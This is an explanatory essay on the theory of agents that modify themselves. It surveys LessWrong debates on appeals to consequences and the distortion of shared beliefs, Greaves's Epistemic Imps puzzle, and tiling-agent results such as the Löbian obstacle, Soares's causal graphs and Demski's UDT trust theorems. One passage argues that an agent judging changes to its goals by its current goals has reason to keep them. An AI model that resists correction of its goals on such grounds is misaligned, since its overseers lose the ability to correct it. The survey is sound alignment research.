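Contributors to LessWrong argued about these questions at length in 2019, mostly using example conversations between people. Jessica Taylor's dialogue is about a charity, People Against Drowning Puppies, which claims to have saved 2,170 puppies in a year on a budget of $1.2 million, or $553 per puppy. Carter has spoken to former employees and thinks the real number is 138, which would be about $8,700 per puppy. Quinn tells him that saying this is bad, whether or not it is true.

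Carter agrees that bad effects can be a reason to keep quiet, but he wants Quinn to show that the effects would be bad. Quinn argues that the charity is good, so criticism that costs it donations will cause more puppies to drown. Carter's figures cast doubt on whether the charity is good, but when he says so, Quinn objects that it is uncivil to call the charity's staff dishonest. Whenever Carter tries to check Quinn's argument, Quinn makes another appeal to consequences, and they never settle how many puppies the charity saved. Quinn is in the same position as the café owner, because the belief in dispute makes the evidence against it look harmful.

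They eventually agree on a compromise. People may consider consequences when they choose the norms of a discussion. They might decide, for example, not to discuss anyone's sex life without that person's consent. But once the norms are set, nobody may answer an argument by saying that it would do harm. Individuals can still keep things to themselves, since Carter doesn't think people have a duty to say every true thing they know.

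In the discussion that followed, Taylor compared an appeal to consequences to removing your opponent's king from a chessboard by hand. You might do this as a joke or to demonstrate a position, but if it were a legal move, nobody would need to play well. She thought these appeals changed the subject, which is fine if everyone agrees to it. One reader asked why people could not listen to the reasons against saying something, revise their estimate of the good and harm it would do, and carry on. Taylor thought this made it too easy to silence people.

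For the compromise to work, even a group that chooses all its norms by their consequences must also discuss those consequences without allowing the objection that it is harmful to question a norm. If Quinn could raise that objection, nobody could find out whether the norm had good effects.

Jeff Kaufman thought the puppy example was misleading because Carter's criticism does more good than harm. In *Appeals to Consequences*, he offered a harder case, in which Carter runs a small study of a new infant vaccine and finds higher rates of autism among the children who received it. Other researchers might repeat the study and confirm the result, leading doctors to abandon the vaccine, or they might find that something went wrong in the original study. But newspapers might also report that scientists had finally admitted that vaccines cause autism, and people might then refuse unrelated vaccines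 and die of measles.

Kaufman advises Carter to tell other researchers and the regulator, and to seek money for a larger study, but not to go to the mainstream press. More generally, he thinks people should talk freely among friends and colleagues, but take more care with larger audiences that share less of their background knowledge.

Taylor replied that the study is also evidence about vaccines, so Carter should revise his own opinion before he estimates how much harm publicity would do. Other researchers might have found the same thing and kept quiet. Taylor's point is compatible with Kaufman's advice, which is about whom Carter should tell. Carter doesn't have to believe anything against his evidence in the vaccine case, and he needs an accurate opinion of his own study to decide how widely to share it.

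But keeping quiet does affect what other people can learn. Zack Davis, another contributor, stressed that evidence passes along a chain only if each link responds to the one before it. Suppose a river keeper reports "normal" on 95% of days when the water is normal and on 10% of days when it is dangerously high. Hearing "normal" then multiplies the odds that the water is normal by 9.5. If the keeper always reports "normal" because alarms are bad for trade, the report leaves those odds unchanged, even on days when it is true.

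One commenter concluded from such cases that if people suppress the evidence against a claim, belief in the claim becomes unreliable, so nobody can use it to justify the suppression. Another commenter, who opposed laws against Holocaust denial and had relatives who survived the Holocaust, replied that those laws did not make the belief unreliable, because unrestricted investigations had already established the facts and survivors knew them from experience. The first commenter accepted this for people who had seen the unfiltered evidence, but said their number would shrink over time. A machine that stops checking a belief has a similar problem if its later versions inherit the belief without the evidence for it.

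### Redefining "danger"

The same debate extended to the meanings of words. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that people should use "lie" only for statements the speaker knows to be false. Taylor also used it for some unconscious self-deception. Alexander thought this broader use would make people angry and defensive, and so less willing to hear that they might be biased.

Davis also tended to avoid the broader use, but he rejected this reason. If a man's statements mislead people who trust him, and he could reasonably have avoided this, he has misled them whatever anyone calls his statements. Davis thought that whether something is a lie, like any other question of fact, does not depend on the bad effects of calling it one.

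Alexander replied that definitions are choices. The structure of the world limits which definitions are useful but leaves many open, and people can choose among those only by their consequences. He compared this to designing a programming language. If programmers would often forget to end their lines with semicolons, and their programs would then crash, that is a good reason not to require semicolons.

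Another participant raised the word "danger". Everything is dangerous to some degree, with no obvious gap between dangerous and safe things, so people seem to have to decide where to draw the line. Davis agreed that this decision was subjective, but said it should not depend on how much it would frighten people to hear something called a danger. Their fear might be a reason not to tell them about it. But changing the meaning of "danger" to spare them would be wireheading, because they would be no safer and would lose the word they need to describe the threat.

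Suppose a town council keeps a list of dangerous bridges, defined as those with more than a 1% chance of collapsing within a year. The list has twelve bridges and upsets people, so the council raises the threshold to 10%, which leaves two. People feel better, but all twelve bridges are as weak as they were. When the town's engineers later use the list to plan repairs, they leave out ten bridges that need work.

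This counts as wireheading if the council wanted safe bridges and used the length of the list to measure its progress, because it has improved the measure without making the bridges safer. It isn't wireheading if the council only wanted to calm people down, since it has done that.

Davis's later *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* states the distinction more generally. Someone can value how well a model predicts particular facts about the world, or value features of the model itself. People who want to predict different things may reasonably use different categories, as when a cook calls a tomato a vegetable and a botanist calls it a fruit. But a council that wants a short list values a feature of its model, much as an agent with a taped-over camera values a feature of its record.

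Alexander's semicolon argument passes this test, because crashes are facts about how well the language works. His argument about anger is harder to classify. As a later commenter noted, if people stop listening when someone calls them liars, they end up understanding the world less well. Under the test, we can count that loss of accuracy when deciding what a word should mean, but not the anger itself. Anger may still be a good reason not to say the word aloud.

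### Why not weigh these consequences like any others?

Wei Dai, another contributor, asked Davis why anyone should exclude such consequences completely. Presumably Davis wanted people to ignore fear when defining "danger" because considering it would have worse results in the long run. In that case, Dai suggested, they could weigh the fear against the damage to the language. The damage would usually matter more, but an unusually harmful label might justify an exception. Dai thought a strict rule made sense only if people were too irrational to weigh the two properly and could not learn to.

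Davis said that he did think this, but he also gave an argument that did not depend on people being irrational. Suppose ten agents share a map, and each can make it slightly less accurate for some private benefit. Each distortion gives its author 3 but takes 1 from every agent, including the author, so a single distortion leaves its author 2 better off. If all ten distort the map, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending up 7 worse off. They would therefore all prefer a rule against distorting it. Accuracy is also a natural standard for them to agree on, because they want different distortions but can all use an accurate map.

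Dai replied that appeals to consequences will usually fail to persuade anyone when people want different things, but that this is no reason to refuse to consider them in the rare cases when people's interests coincide. The argument also applies less directly to a single agent, whose beliefs, plans and goals need not compete as different people's interests do. An agent that distorts its own beliefs suffers all the harm itself, and it can take that harm into account as long as it can still estimate it accurately.

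Vladimir Nesov, who had joined the discussion, gave an answer that does apply to a single agent. In his view, an agent that only serves a purpose has no part devoted to accurate beliefs or good plans. It has whatever beliefs and plans serve the purpose at the time. In an agent designed in parts, each part relies on the others to do their jobs. Planning relies on knowledge, for example, and exploration improves that knowledge. If the part that holds knowledge accepts a claim for any reason other than evidence of its truth, the other parts can no longer rely on it.

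Nesov compared this to patching a computer program. Suppose one procedure always returns its results in alphabetical order, and other procedures depend on this. A programmer finds that the program runs faster if the procedure sometimes skips the sorting. The change may help today, but afterwards nobody can assume the results are in order, and procedures that looked correct may fail. Dai replied that programmers often make such compromises, and that a careful one would update the procedure's description and check that the rest of the program still worked.

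Nesov thought that this would be much harder to do for beliefs, because they are described as something that should reflect the world as accurately as possible. If an agent changes that description to allow useful falsehoods, no part of the agent is left just to hold what is true. It could instead label some beliefs as adopted for their effects and keep them apart from the rest. But then its designers would have to decide whether it should plan with the labelled beliefs, investigate them or let them shape its goals. The agent would also lack ordinary knowledge on the subjects those beliefs cover. Nesov allowed that a more developed design might manage this kind of hypocrisy reliably.

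Nesov's answer explains why a consequentialist might want part of itself to ignore consequences. In effect, the agent would choose a rule for forming beliefs because the rule has good results, much as Taylor's characters choose the norms of a discussion. Nesov does not rule out the rare exceptions that Dai had in mind. A large enough prize could make a single false belief worthwhile, even after the agent had accounted for everything that relied on that belief.

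But to find such exceptions, an agent would first have to work out what is true, and then decide whether to believe something else. If it wrongly keeps a true belief, it can reconsider later, but if it wrongly adopts a false one, it may end up like the café owner, who no longer sees any reason to check. A cautious agent would therefore require a much larger benefit than a simple calculation suggests, or follow a rule against making such calculations at all.

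The argument in the first section extends this thinking from beliefs to the agent's goals and its method of choosing. On this view, consequentialism does not tile, and an agent can protect itself only by refusing to consider some consequences. The LessWrong debate offers good reasons for an agent not to choose its beliefs by their consequences. It gives less support to the wider claim, because an agent that keeps its beliefs accurate can foresee the effects of changing its goals, and judging those effects by its current goals gives it a reason to keep those goals.

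### Epistemic Imps

One contributor to the debate proposed a "citadel" in which people would consider only the truth of what they said and ignore its effects on the outside world. Another objected on theoretical grounds that a mind is physical, so caring only about truth means caring about one particular consequence, the existence of a physical system with accurate beliefs. An agent with this goal could still choose its beliefs by their consequences, if accuracy were the only consequence it counted.

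In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves showed that even this agent can have a reason to believe something against its evidence. She considered agents that choose their credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, to be as accurate as possible. A standard measure of inaccuracy is the squared gap between a credence and the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If your credence in rain is 0.7 and it rains, your inaccuracy is $0.3^2=0.09$.

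An agent normally does best on this measure by following the evidence. If the chance of rain is 70%, a credence of $q$ has an expected penalty of $0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$, which is lowest when $q$ is 0.7. This calculation assumes that the agent's credence does not affect the chance of rain. Greaves's example, Epistemic Imps, drops the assumption that credences don't affect what they are about.

Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. Each will come out to play with probability $1-x/2$, where $x$ is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the others has a one-half chance of coming out, and if she is certain that no child is there, they will all come out. Emily has to choose a credence about the child she can see and, for each child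 in the summerhouse, a credence that the child will come out.

Her best credence about each summerhouse child is the actual chance that the child will come out. This leaves an expected penalty equal to the chance of coming out times the chance of staying in. Adding the penalty for the child in front of her gives

$$(1-x)^2+10\cdot\Big(1-\frac{x}{2}\Big)\frac{x}{2}=1+3x-\frac{3}{2}x^2$$

The total is lowest when $x=0$ and rises all the way to $x=1$:

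| Credence that a child is in front of her | Penalty for that belief | Chance that each other child comes out | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

If Emily wants only to be accurate, she should become certain that the child in front of her is not there. She will then be completely wrong about that child but completely right about the ten in the summerhouse. With $n$ children in the summerhouse, believing what she sees has an expected penalty of $n/4$ and denying it has a penalty of 1, so she gains from denying it only if $n$ is more than four.

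Most people would say it is irrational for Emily to deny what she sees. Greaves tried several versions of decision theory on this and other puzzles. One version, which evaluates credences by what adopting them would cause, handled most of the puzzles well. But she found no version that gave the intuitive answer in cases like Imps. She took this as support for the view that our ordinary idea of rational belief does not match any rule for choosing beliefs by their consequences.

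Emily makes the garden more predictable, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker filled its view with zeros because zeros are easy to predict. Unlike the prediction seeker, she does this by changing what the children actually do, so her beliefs about them are accurate. This makes it awkward to call her choice wireheading, and if her aim is the smallest total penalty, she has achieved it.

Her calculation is also circular in the way described earlier. She can work out that the false belief brings a penalty of only 1 because she knows there is a child in front of her, and she then gives up that knowledge. Afterwards, she is certain that no child is there and that the other ten will come out, so she expects a total penalty of 0.

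A machine whose beliefs other agents can inspect may face situations similar to Emily's, since those agents can respond to what it believes as well as to what it does. The mind reading in her case is therefore not enough reason to set it aside. Davis set aside similar cases when he suggested concentrating on decision-determined problems, in which an agent's payoff depends on what it decides and not on how it reached the decision. He admitted that this could not be the complete theory, because an agent's beliefs are themselves part of the world they describe.

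### Berker's objection

In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (2013), Selim Berker argued that Emily's mistake is to trade one belief against others. In his example, which involves no mind reading, an atheist scientist wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, but he lies too badly to pretend. If he could make himself believe in God, he would get the grant, and his research would give him many important true beliefs and correct many false ones. Berker thinks that even a far more accurate picture of the world would not justify his belief in God, because none of those later discoveries is evidence that God exists.

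The title alludes to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, since it allows a large loss to one person if others gain enough. Berker thinks theories that judge beliefs by their contribution to overall accuracy similarly ignore the separateness of propositions. Whether someone should believe a proposition depends on the evidence for it, and gains in accuracy about other propositions cannot make up for a lack of evidence.

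The difficulty remains if an agent evaluates general methods of forming beliefs instead of individual beliefs. Berker imagines a person who, whenever he wonders whether a number is prime, concludes that it is not. This method is right about 83% of the time for numbers up to 1,000 and about 92% for numbers up to a million. Its success rate approaches 100% as the range grows, because primes become rarer. Yet he reaches his answer without considering the number itself, and he is wrong about every prime.

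A rule for forming beliefs can have good consequences overall without following the evidence in each case. Nesov's answer might suggest choosing belief-forming rules by their consequences, but a designer who wants an agent to follow the evidence has to specify that directly.

A consequentialist can accept much of what Berker says by distinguishing good evidence for a belief from good reason to make oneself hold it. The scientist might lack good evidence for God's existence and still have good reason to make himself believe in God, just as Kaufman's Carter can believe his result is sound and still decide not to call a newspaper. On this view, if Emily cared only about accuracy, she would be right to take a pill that made her doubt her eyes, although the belief it gave her would be unjustified.

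The reply works only if the agent can answer the first question without regard to the second. The scientist must assess his evidence honestly to know that he would be deceiving himself, and he must forecast his research honestly to know whether the deception would be worthwhile. So premise 1 is correct in that a consequentialist can treat adopting a belief as an action, provided that it judges what the evidence supports by something other than consequences.

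## Can a consequentialist trust a successor that reasons as well as it does?

An agent that judges evidence honestly may still be unable to show that its successor will reason well. The theorem about realistic agents assumed that the agent knows what each modification will do. The agent usually cannot know this when the modification is a new reasoner, because the point of building one is to work out things the agent has not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, tried to describe agents that would approve successors very like themselves. The most straightforward approach fails because of Löb's theorem.

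These agents act only on what they can prove. This standard is strict, but a valid proof from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion, while weaker standards let errors build up. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting an agent's goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

### A computer that hands over the helm

Suppose a ship's computer has the goal $G$, that the ship never runs aground. It reasons in a theory $T$, a set of axioms and rules of proof. $T$ might be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA can also describe computer programs and proofs, because numbers can encode both. The computer takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves $b\to G$, "if the computer does $b$, the ship never runs aground".

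The ship's computer can hand over the helm to a faster one with the same theory, goal and rule. The new one will sail waters for which the old one has no charts, so the old one cannot predict its actions. Demski and colleagues treat this as an essential feature of the problem. They adopt Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean Principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for successors whose actions the agent cannot predict. The agent has to rely instead on more general facts about how the successor reasons.

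Handing over the helm seems safe, and the old computer might try to prove it like this:

1. The new computer does $b$ only if $T$ proves $b\to G$.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So whatever the new computer does, the ship never runs aground.

The old computer can establish line 1 by reading the new one's code. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but $T$ cannot prove line 2 even if it is true.

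### Löb's theorem

Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$, and $T\vdash\varphi$ when $T$ does prove it. Löb's theorem applies to any theory that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can also prove $\varphi$ itself.

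The proof needs three facts about such theories:

- (a) If $T$ proves $\alpha$, it also proves $\Box\alpha$.
- (b) $T$ proves that if $\Box(\alpha\to\beta)$ and $\Box\alpha$, then $\Box\beta$.
- (c) $T$ proves that if $\Box\alpha$, then $\Box\Box\alpha$.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any $\varphi$, there is a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". If $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, it can prove each line below:

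| Line | What $T$ proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\to\varphi)$ | The choice of $\psi$ |
| 2 | $\Box\psi\to\Box(\Box\psi\to\varphi)$ | Line 1, with (a) and (b) |
| 3 | $\Box\psi\to(\Box\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi)$ | Line 2, with (b) |
| 4 | $\Box\psi\to\Box\Box\psi$ | Fact (c) |
| 5 | $\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$ | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ | The assumption |
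| 7 | $\Box\psi\to\varphi$ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | $\psi$ | Lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | $\Box\psi$ | Line 8, with (a) |
| 10 | $\varphi$ | Lines 7 and 9 |

The proof works for any sentence $\varphi$, including "0 = 1". If $T$ could prove that all its theorems are true, it would therefore prove "0 = 1". So a consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness, the claim made in line 2 of the ship's argument.

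For each action $b$ that the new computer might take, the old one needs to prove

$$\Box(b\to G)\to(b\to G)$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only if it already proves $b\to G$. The old computer would therefore have to prove that each of these actions is safe, including steering onto the rocks. The new computer would presumably never find a proof that steering onto the rocks is safe, so it would never do it. But the old computer cannot prove that no such proof exists. A theory that proves there is something it cannot prove also proves its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

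This is the Löbian obstacle. It rules out general trust given in advance, but the old computer can still accept a particular proof that it has checked. The new computer could send each of its proofs back for approval. That would help only while the old computer was still there to check them, and the new one could never act faster than the old one could check.

### A chain of three agents

An obvious repair is to give the parent an extra assumption that its successor's theory is sound. Let $T_0$ be PA. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus similar axioms about $T_1$. Three agents use these theories:

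| Agent | Its theory | Which of these theories it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| $A_2$ | $T_2$ | $T_1$ and $T_0$ |
| $A_1$ | $T_1$ | $T_0$ |
| $A_0$ | $T_0$ | None |

$A_2$ can approve $A_1$ because it knows that $A_1$ acts only when $T_1$ proves that the action achieves the goal, and $A_2$'s extra axioms state that whatever $T_1$ proves is true. Building $A_0$ is one of the actions $A_1$ might take, so $A_2$ does not need to examine $A_0$ separately. $A_1$ can approve $A_0$ by the same argument.

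$A_0$ can still act directly, but it cannot approve another agent that uses $T_0$. It could build one that uses only part of PA, but if each successor did the same, they would eventually have too little arithmetic to be useful.

The later agents are weaker. For example, Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers always return to zero, although many of them first grow enormously. $T_1$ can prove this theorem, but $T_0$ cannot. If the safety of an action depended on the theorem, $A_1$ could take the action, but $A_0$ would have to refuse.

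The designers also have to decide in advance how many successors there will be. For a thousand rewrites they could start with $T_{1000}$, but each rewrite would leave the agent able to prove less, even if the rewrite was meant to make it more capable. They can't avoid the chain by using a single theory with an axiom that all its own theorems are true, including those that depend on the axiom, because by Löb's theorem such a theory would prove every statement, true or false.

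### Two constructions that avoid the bottom of the chain

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, one of which uses an infinite sequence of theories, each weaker than the one before. They claimed only to have partly solved the underlying problem.

Let $P_0$ be PA, and let each $P_{m+1}$ be $P_m$ plus the statement that $P_m$ is consistent. ZFC is the standard theory of sets, strong enough for almost all of mathematics. The theory $S_n$ consists of PA plus the axiom that if ZFC is inconsistent, and the first proof of a contradiction in it has code number $k$, then $P_{k-n}$ is consistent. The index $k-n$ decreases as $n$ increases, but mathematicians generally expect ZFC to be consistent, in which case $k$ does not exist.

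$S_n$ can prove that $S_{n+1}$ is consistent by considering two cases. If ZFC is consistent, then so is $S_{n+1}$, because ZFC proves all the axioms of $S_{n+1}$. If ZFC is inconsistent, then $S_{n+1}$ amounts to PA plus the statement that $P_{k-n-1}$ is consistent. $P_{k-n}$ contains this theory and is consistent by the axiom of $S_n$. So an agent using $S_1$ can build one using $S_2$, which can build one using $S_3$, and so on indefinitely.

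Each successor is still weaker than its parent. A parent's trust in its successor also depends on an axiom about a contradiction in ZFC that probably does not exist, which seems an odd basis for trust. And since each theory proves only that the next is consistent, the parent can rely only on conclusions that a finite calculation would refute if they were false. "The ship never runs aground" may be such a conclusion, unlike "The ship eventually reaches port", because a computer simulation of the ship would reveal any grounding after finitely many steps.

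Another construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every generation the same theory. This theory, $T_\kappa$, adds to PA a symbol $\kappa$, which stands for an unknown whole number, and the following axioms for every statement $\varphi$:

$$\text{if } \kappa>0 \text{ and } T_\kappa\vdash\varphi(\kappa),\ \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa-1)$$

The axioms therefore state that anything the theory proves is true when $\kappa$ is reduced by one. They are safe to add because they are true for every value of $\kappa$, by induction. When $\kappa=0$ they state nothing. If they are true when $\kappa=n$, then everything $T_\kappa$ proves is true when $\kappa=n$, which is all the axioms state when $\kappa=n+1$.

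To use this theory, the ship's computer needs a slightly different goal. At hour $t$, it acts only if it can prove the ship will stay afloat until hour $t+\kappa$. Its successor takes over at hour $t+1$ and acts only if it can prove the ship will stay afloat until hour $t+1+\kappa$. The computer replaces $\kappa$ with $\kappa-1$ in the successor's conclusion and gets that the ship stays afloat until hour $t+\kappa$, which is what it needed to prove. If $\kappa$ is 0, the computer only needs the ship to be afloat now.

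The successor can follow the same rule with the same theory, so the design tiles. An outsider who knows that the axioms are true for every $n$ can conclude that the ship will stay afloat forever, although the computer cannot. But the method works better for avoiding something than for achieving something. If the goal were to reach port by hour $t+\kappa$, the ship would already have to be there when $\kappa$ was 0.

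That limit may be a good thing. Suppose an agent wanted a button pressed eventually and fully trusted successors that had the same goal. It could leave the job to tomorrow's agent, because it could prove that the button would be pressed. Every later agent could do the same, and then nobody would ever press the button. A satisfactory theory of trust has to let agents rely on their successors without allowing this procrastination paradox.

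### Soares's agents in causal graphs

Besides trusting the successor's logic, the parent has to know that the successor will run as intended. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) sets out what a parent would need to prove. In a causal graph, arrows between points, called nodes, show what affects what. The agent is a node that receives an observation and produces an action. It can build a successor if its action determines what program another node runs.

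Soares's agent has a suggester, which looks for an action and a proof in favour of it, and a verifier, which checks the proof. If the verifier accepts the proof, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows a fallback policy. The proof has to establish that

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid O=o,\ \mathrm{do}(A:=a)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid O=o,\ \mathrm{do}(A:=\pi_{\mathrm{fb}}(o))]$$

where $o$ is what the agent has observed, $a$ is the suggested action, $\pi_{\mathrm{fb}}(o)$ is what the fallback policy would do, and "do" means that the agent sets its action to that value. The suggested action must therefore have at least as much expected utility as the fallback.

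A parent can approve a successor if it can prove four things:

- The successor either follows its own fallback policy or has a proof that its chosen action does at least as well.
- The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the parent's.
- Whatever the successor's theory proves is true.
- The node will run the program that the parent tries to install.

If the successor reasons as well as its parent, its actions are at least as good as its own fallback, which is at least as good as the parent's fallback. The parent does not need to predict any of the successor's actions.

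The fourth requirement is unrealistic because installation can fail, so Soares replaced it and adjusted the requirement about fallbacks to make the parent weigh the chance of failure. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 50. A properly installed successor would be worth at least 60, the value of its own fallback, and a botched one would be worth 10. With a 90% chance of success, building the successor is worth at least $0.9\times60+0.1\times10=55$, so the parent can approve it. With a 70% chance, the guaranteed value is only 45, so the parent cannot approve it on these grounds, even if the successor would do far better than its own fallback.

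Soares showed how to draw one such graph for Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build and program other robots. But the successor's theory must still be sound, as in line 2 of the ship's argument, and a parent that uses $T$ cannot prove this about a successor that also uses $T$. Soares's result identifies what else a parent needs once it has a theory it can trust, but it does not remove the Löbian obstacle.

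### Replacing proof with probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might assign a high probability to "my successor's conclusions are accurate" without being able to prove it. Demski and colleagues credit him with this observation but note that he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

A suitable agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it has not yet had time to prove or disprove. A logical inductor produces them by simulating a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. It sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. The prices become more accurate the longer the inductor runs.

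Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for such agents, which Sam Eisenstat proved. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step, forever, and its utility depends on the whole sequence of choices. At any step, it could let another program, $B$, make its next $k$ choices. Eisenstat showed that the agent's expected gain from handing over to $B$ approaches zero or becomes negative over time. Later choices affect total utility less and less, so the proof rescales utility at every step. Otherwise the gain would approach zero whether or not the agent trusted itself.

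The result requires several strong assumptions, and each is an obstacle to a more general theorem:

- The agent has to be able to calculate $B$'s choices in advance, so $B$ cannot respond to the environment. This avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is trusting a reasoner one cannot predict.
- The number $k$ has to stay fixed. The proof builds up trust over $k$ steps from trust over single steps, each of which is only approximate. If $k$ increased over time, the errors might not shrink fast enough. Similarly, a swimmer might be sure that steady swimming would bring her to an island, but stay on the beach because she doubts that she would keep swimming.
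- The agent must remember its past choices, or the traders may not find the statements that matter to it. Its later self's judgement is also a poor guide for its present self if the later self will have forgotten something relevant.
- The agent must judge its options well even after a stretch of choices it would not normally have made. In practice it gets no feedback on actions it never takes, and a permanent rewrite of its own code is likely to be one of them.

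The environment also must not penalize the agent for being predictable. Suppose the agent has two options, and the environment simulates it and gives a reward of 0 for the option it would choose and 1 for the other. The agent then expects 0 from making its own choice. But if it thinks it is equally likely to choose either option, it expects ½ from each specific option, so it has a reason to let some other program choose.

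### Demski's account of trust

Demski and colleagues looked for an agent that could trust itself without first working out what it would do. They call the agent that might make a modification the trustor and the one it might modify the trustee. These can be the same AI system at earlier and later times. The same question arises when a person decides whether to trust an AI, and when an AI has to leave a person free to make decisions, including a decision to switch it off. So far, the theorems cover only an agent trusting itself.

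A property rarely tiles, or lasts from one successor to the next, on its own. Suppose a machine never deletes backups because it values the data and foresees that deletion would destroy the data. If it builds a successor that has the same rule but does not value the data, the successor has no reason to give the rule to the next machine. To show that the rule lasts, we would also have to show that the machine's values and its ability to foresee the effects of deletion last. An argument for tiling therefore usually has to cover a whole design.

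The paper's agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced. Roughly, a UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Agents that follow the better-known causal decision theory sometimes want to change how they decide, as in Newcomb's problem. A UDT agent should have less need to bind its later selves, since it already keeps the commitments it would have wanted to make.

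One version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to each possible observation separately, while the other, UDT 1.1, chooses all the responses at once as a single policy. The difference matters when the agent has to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent presses a red or green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing it is on its second turn. It gets \$10 if it presses green both times, \$5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

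UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and picks green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses only its current press, based on what it expects its other self to do. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability $r$, red is worth $5r$ and green is worth $10(1-r)$, so it presses red whenever $r$ is above two-thirds. This agent would gain from an operation that forced both presses to be green.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 is that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, we can describe an effective policy that behaves the same way outwardly without modifying anything. For example, instead of rewiring itself to turn left at red lights, a robot could go through the motions of rewiring itself and then turn left at red lights anyway. In a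 fair world, the two policies have equal utility.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since an environment could punish every agent that left itself unchanged. But we can learn little about trust from the theorem, because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation and no earlier self has to rely on a later one's reasoning. It is also not feasible to build powerful agents this way.

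UDT 1.0 is more promising because it considers each response while uncertain about the others. The paper's first theorem about UDT 1.0 assumes that the agent never faces a coordination problem like the one with the buttons. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because it amounts to assuming that the agent already believes its own decisions are good.

Their main theorem replaces that assumption with five more detailed ones:

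- A self-modification changes the agent's response to just one other observation, and cannot force further modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth the same as the agent choosing that response freely.
- If the agent knows only that a later choice will be the best one, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew exactly what that choice would be.
- The later choice that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination of choices.
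- The agent knows that its other choices come from the same decision rule, though not what they will be.

Write $E(a,a')$ for the expected utility of doing $a$ now and $a'$ later. Suppose a modification does $\hat a$ now and forces $\bar a$ later. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

$$E(\text{modify})=E(\hat a,\bar a)\ \le\ \max_{a,a'}E(a,a')\ \le\ \max_a E(a,\text{best later choice})=\max_a E(a)$$

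The equality on the left is the fairness assumption. The inequality after it holds because no pair of actions is better than the best pair. The next inequality follows from the agent's faith in its later choice. The final equality holds because the agent knows that its later self will follow the same rule, and that this rule will pick the later action in the best pair. The maximums cover only present actions that do not modify the agent, so no modification is strictly better than the best of those actions.

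In the button example, an operation that forces two green presses is worth \$10. If the agent expects its later self to make the best choice, and values that prospect at \$10, it gains nothing from the operation. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that its later self will press red, pressing green without the operation is worth only \$8, so the operation looks \$2 better.

The agent can value its later choice at the full \$10, though, only if it more or less knows that the choice will be green. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. The proof also requires probabilities about the agent's own probabilities. Paul Christiano and others developed a mathematical framework for these, but no real computer could run it.

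Logical inductors are more realistic, but they do not combine easily with UDT. A UDT agent relies on its prior, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet done much computation. To choose a policy, the agent also has to consider all the belief states it might later reach, but a statement describing one of those states is far longer than any statement the inductor currently assigns a probability. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor to deal with this length problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a tiling theorem will follow once they add further conditions, but have not proved one.

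### Work since then

Researchers continue to produce small, self-contained results on this obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts any successor it can prove safe. The program fails to prove that it is safe itself, but a small change to the setup restores its self-trust.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript that shows no sign of peer review, is a more ambitious attempt. It relaxes the assumption that the agent has perfect faith in its later choices. If the agent undervalues a later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most $\varepsilon$. In the button example, $\varepsilon$ is the \$2 by which the agent undervalues its later self.

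The manuscript then argues that an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns from its rewards can reduce the average error to zero. One version assumes that the agent's expectations about one of its choices do not depend on what it does in the other. Another drops this assumption but requires the agent to keep trying every combination of choices, though in an ever smaller share of rounds. The agent does not have to try irreversible self-modifications, because it can test the equivalent behaviour without making the change permanent.

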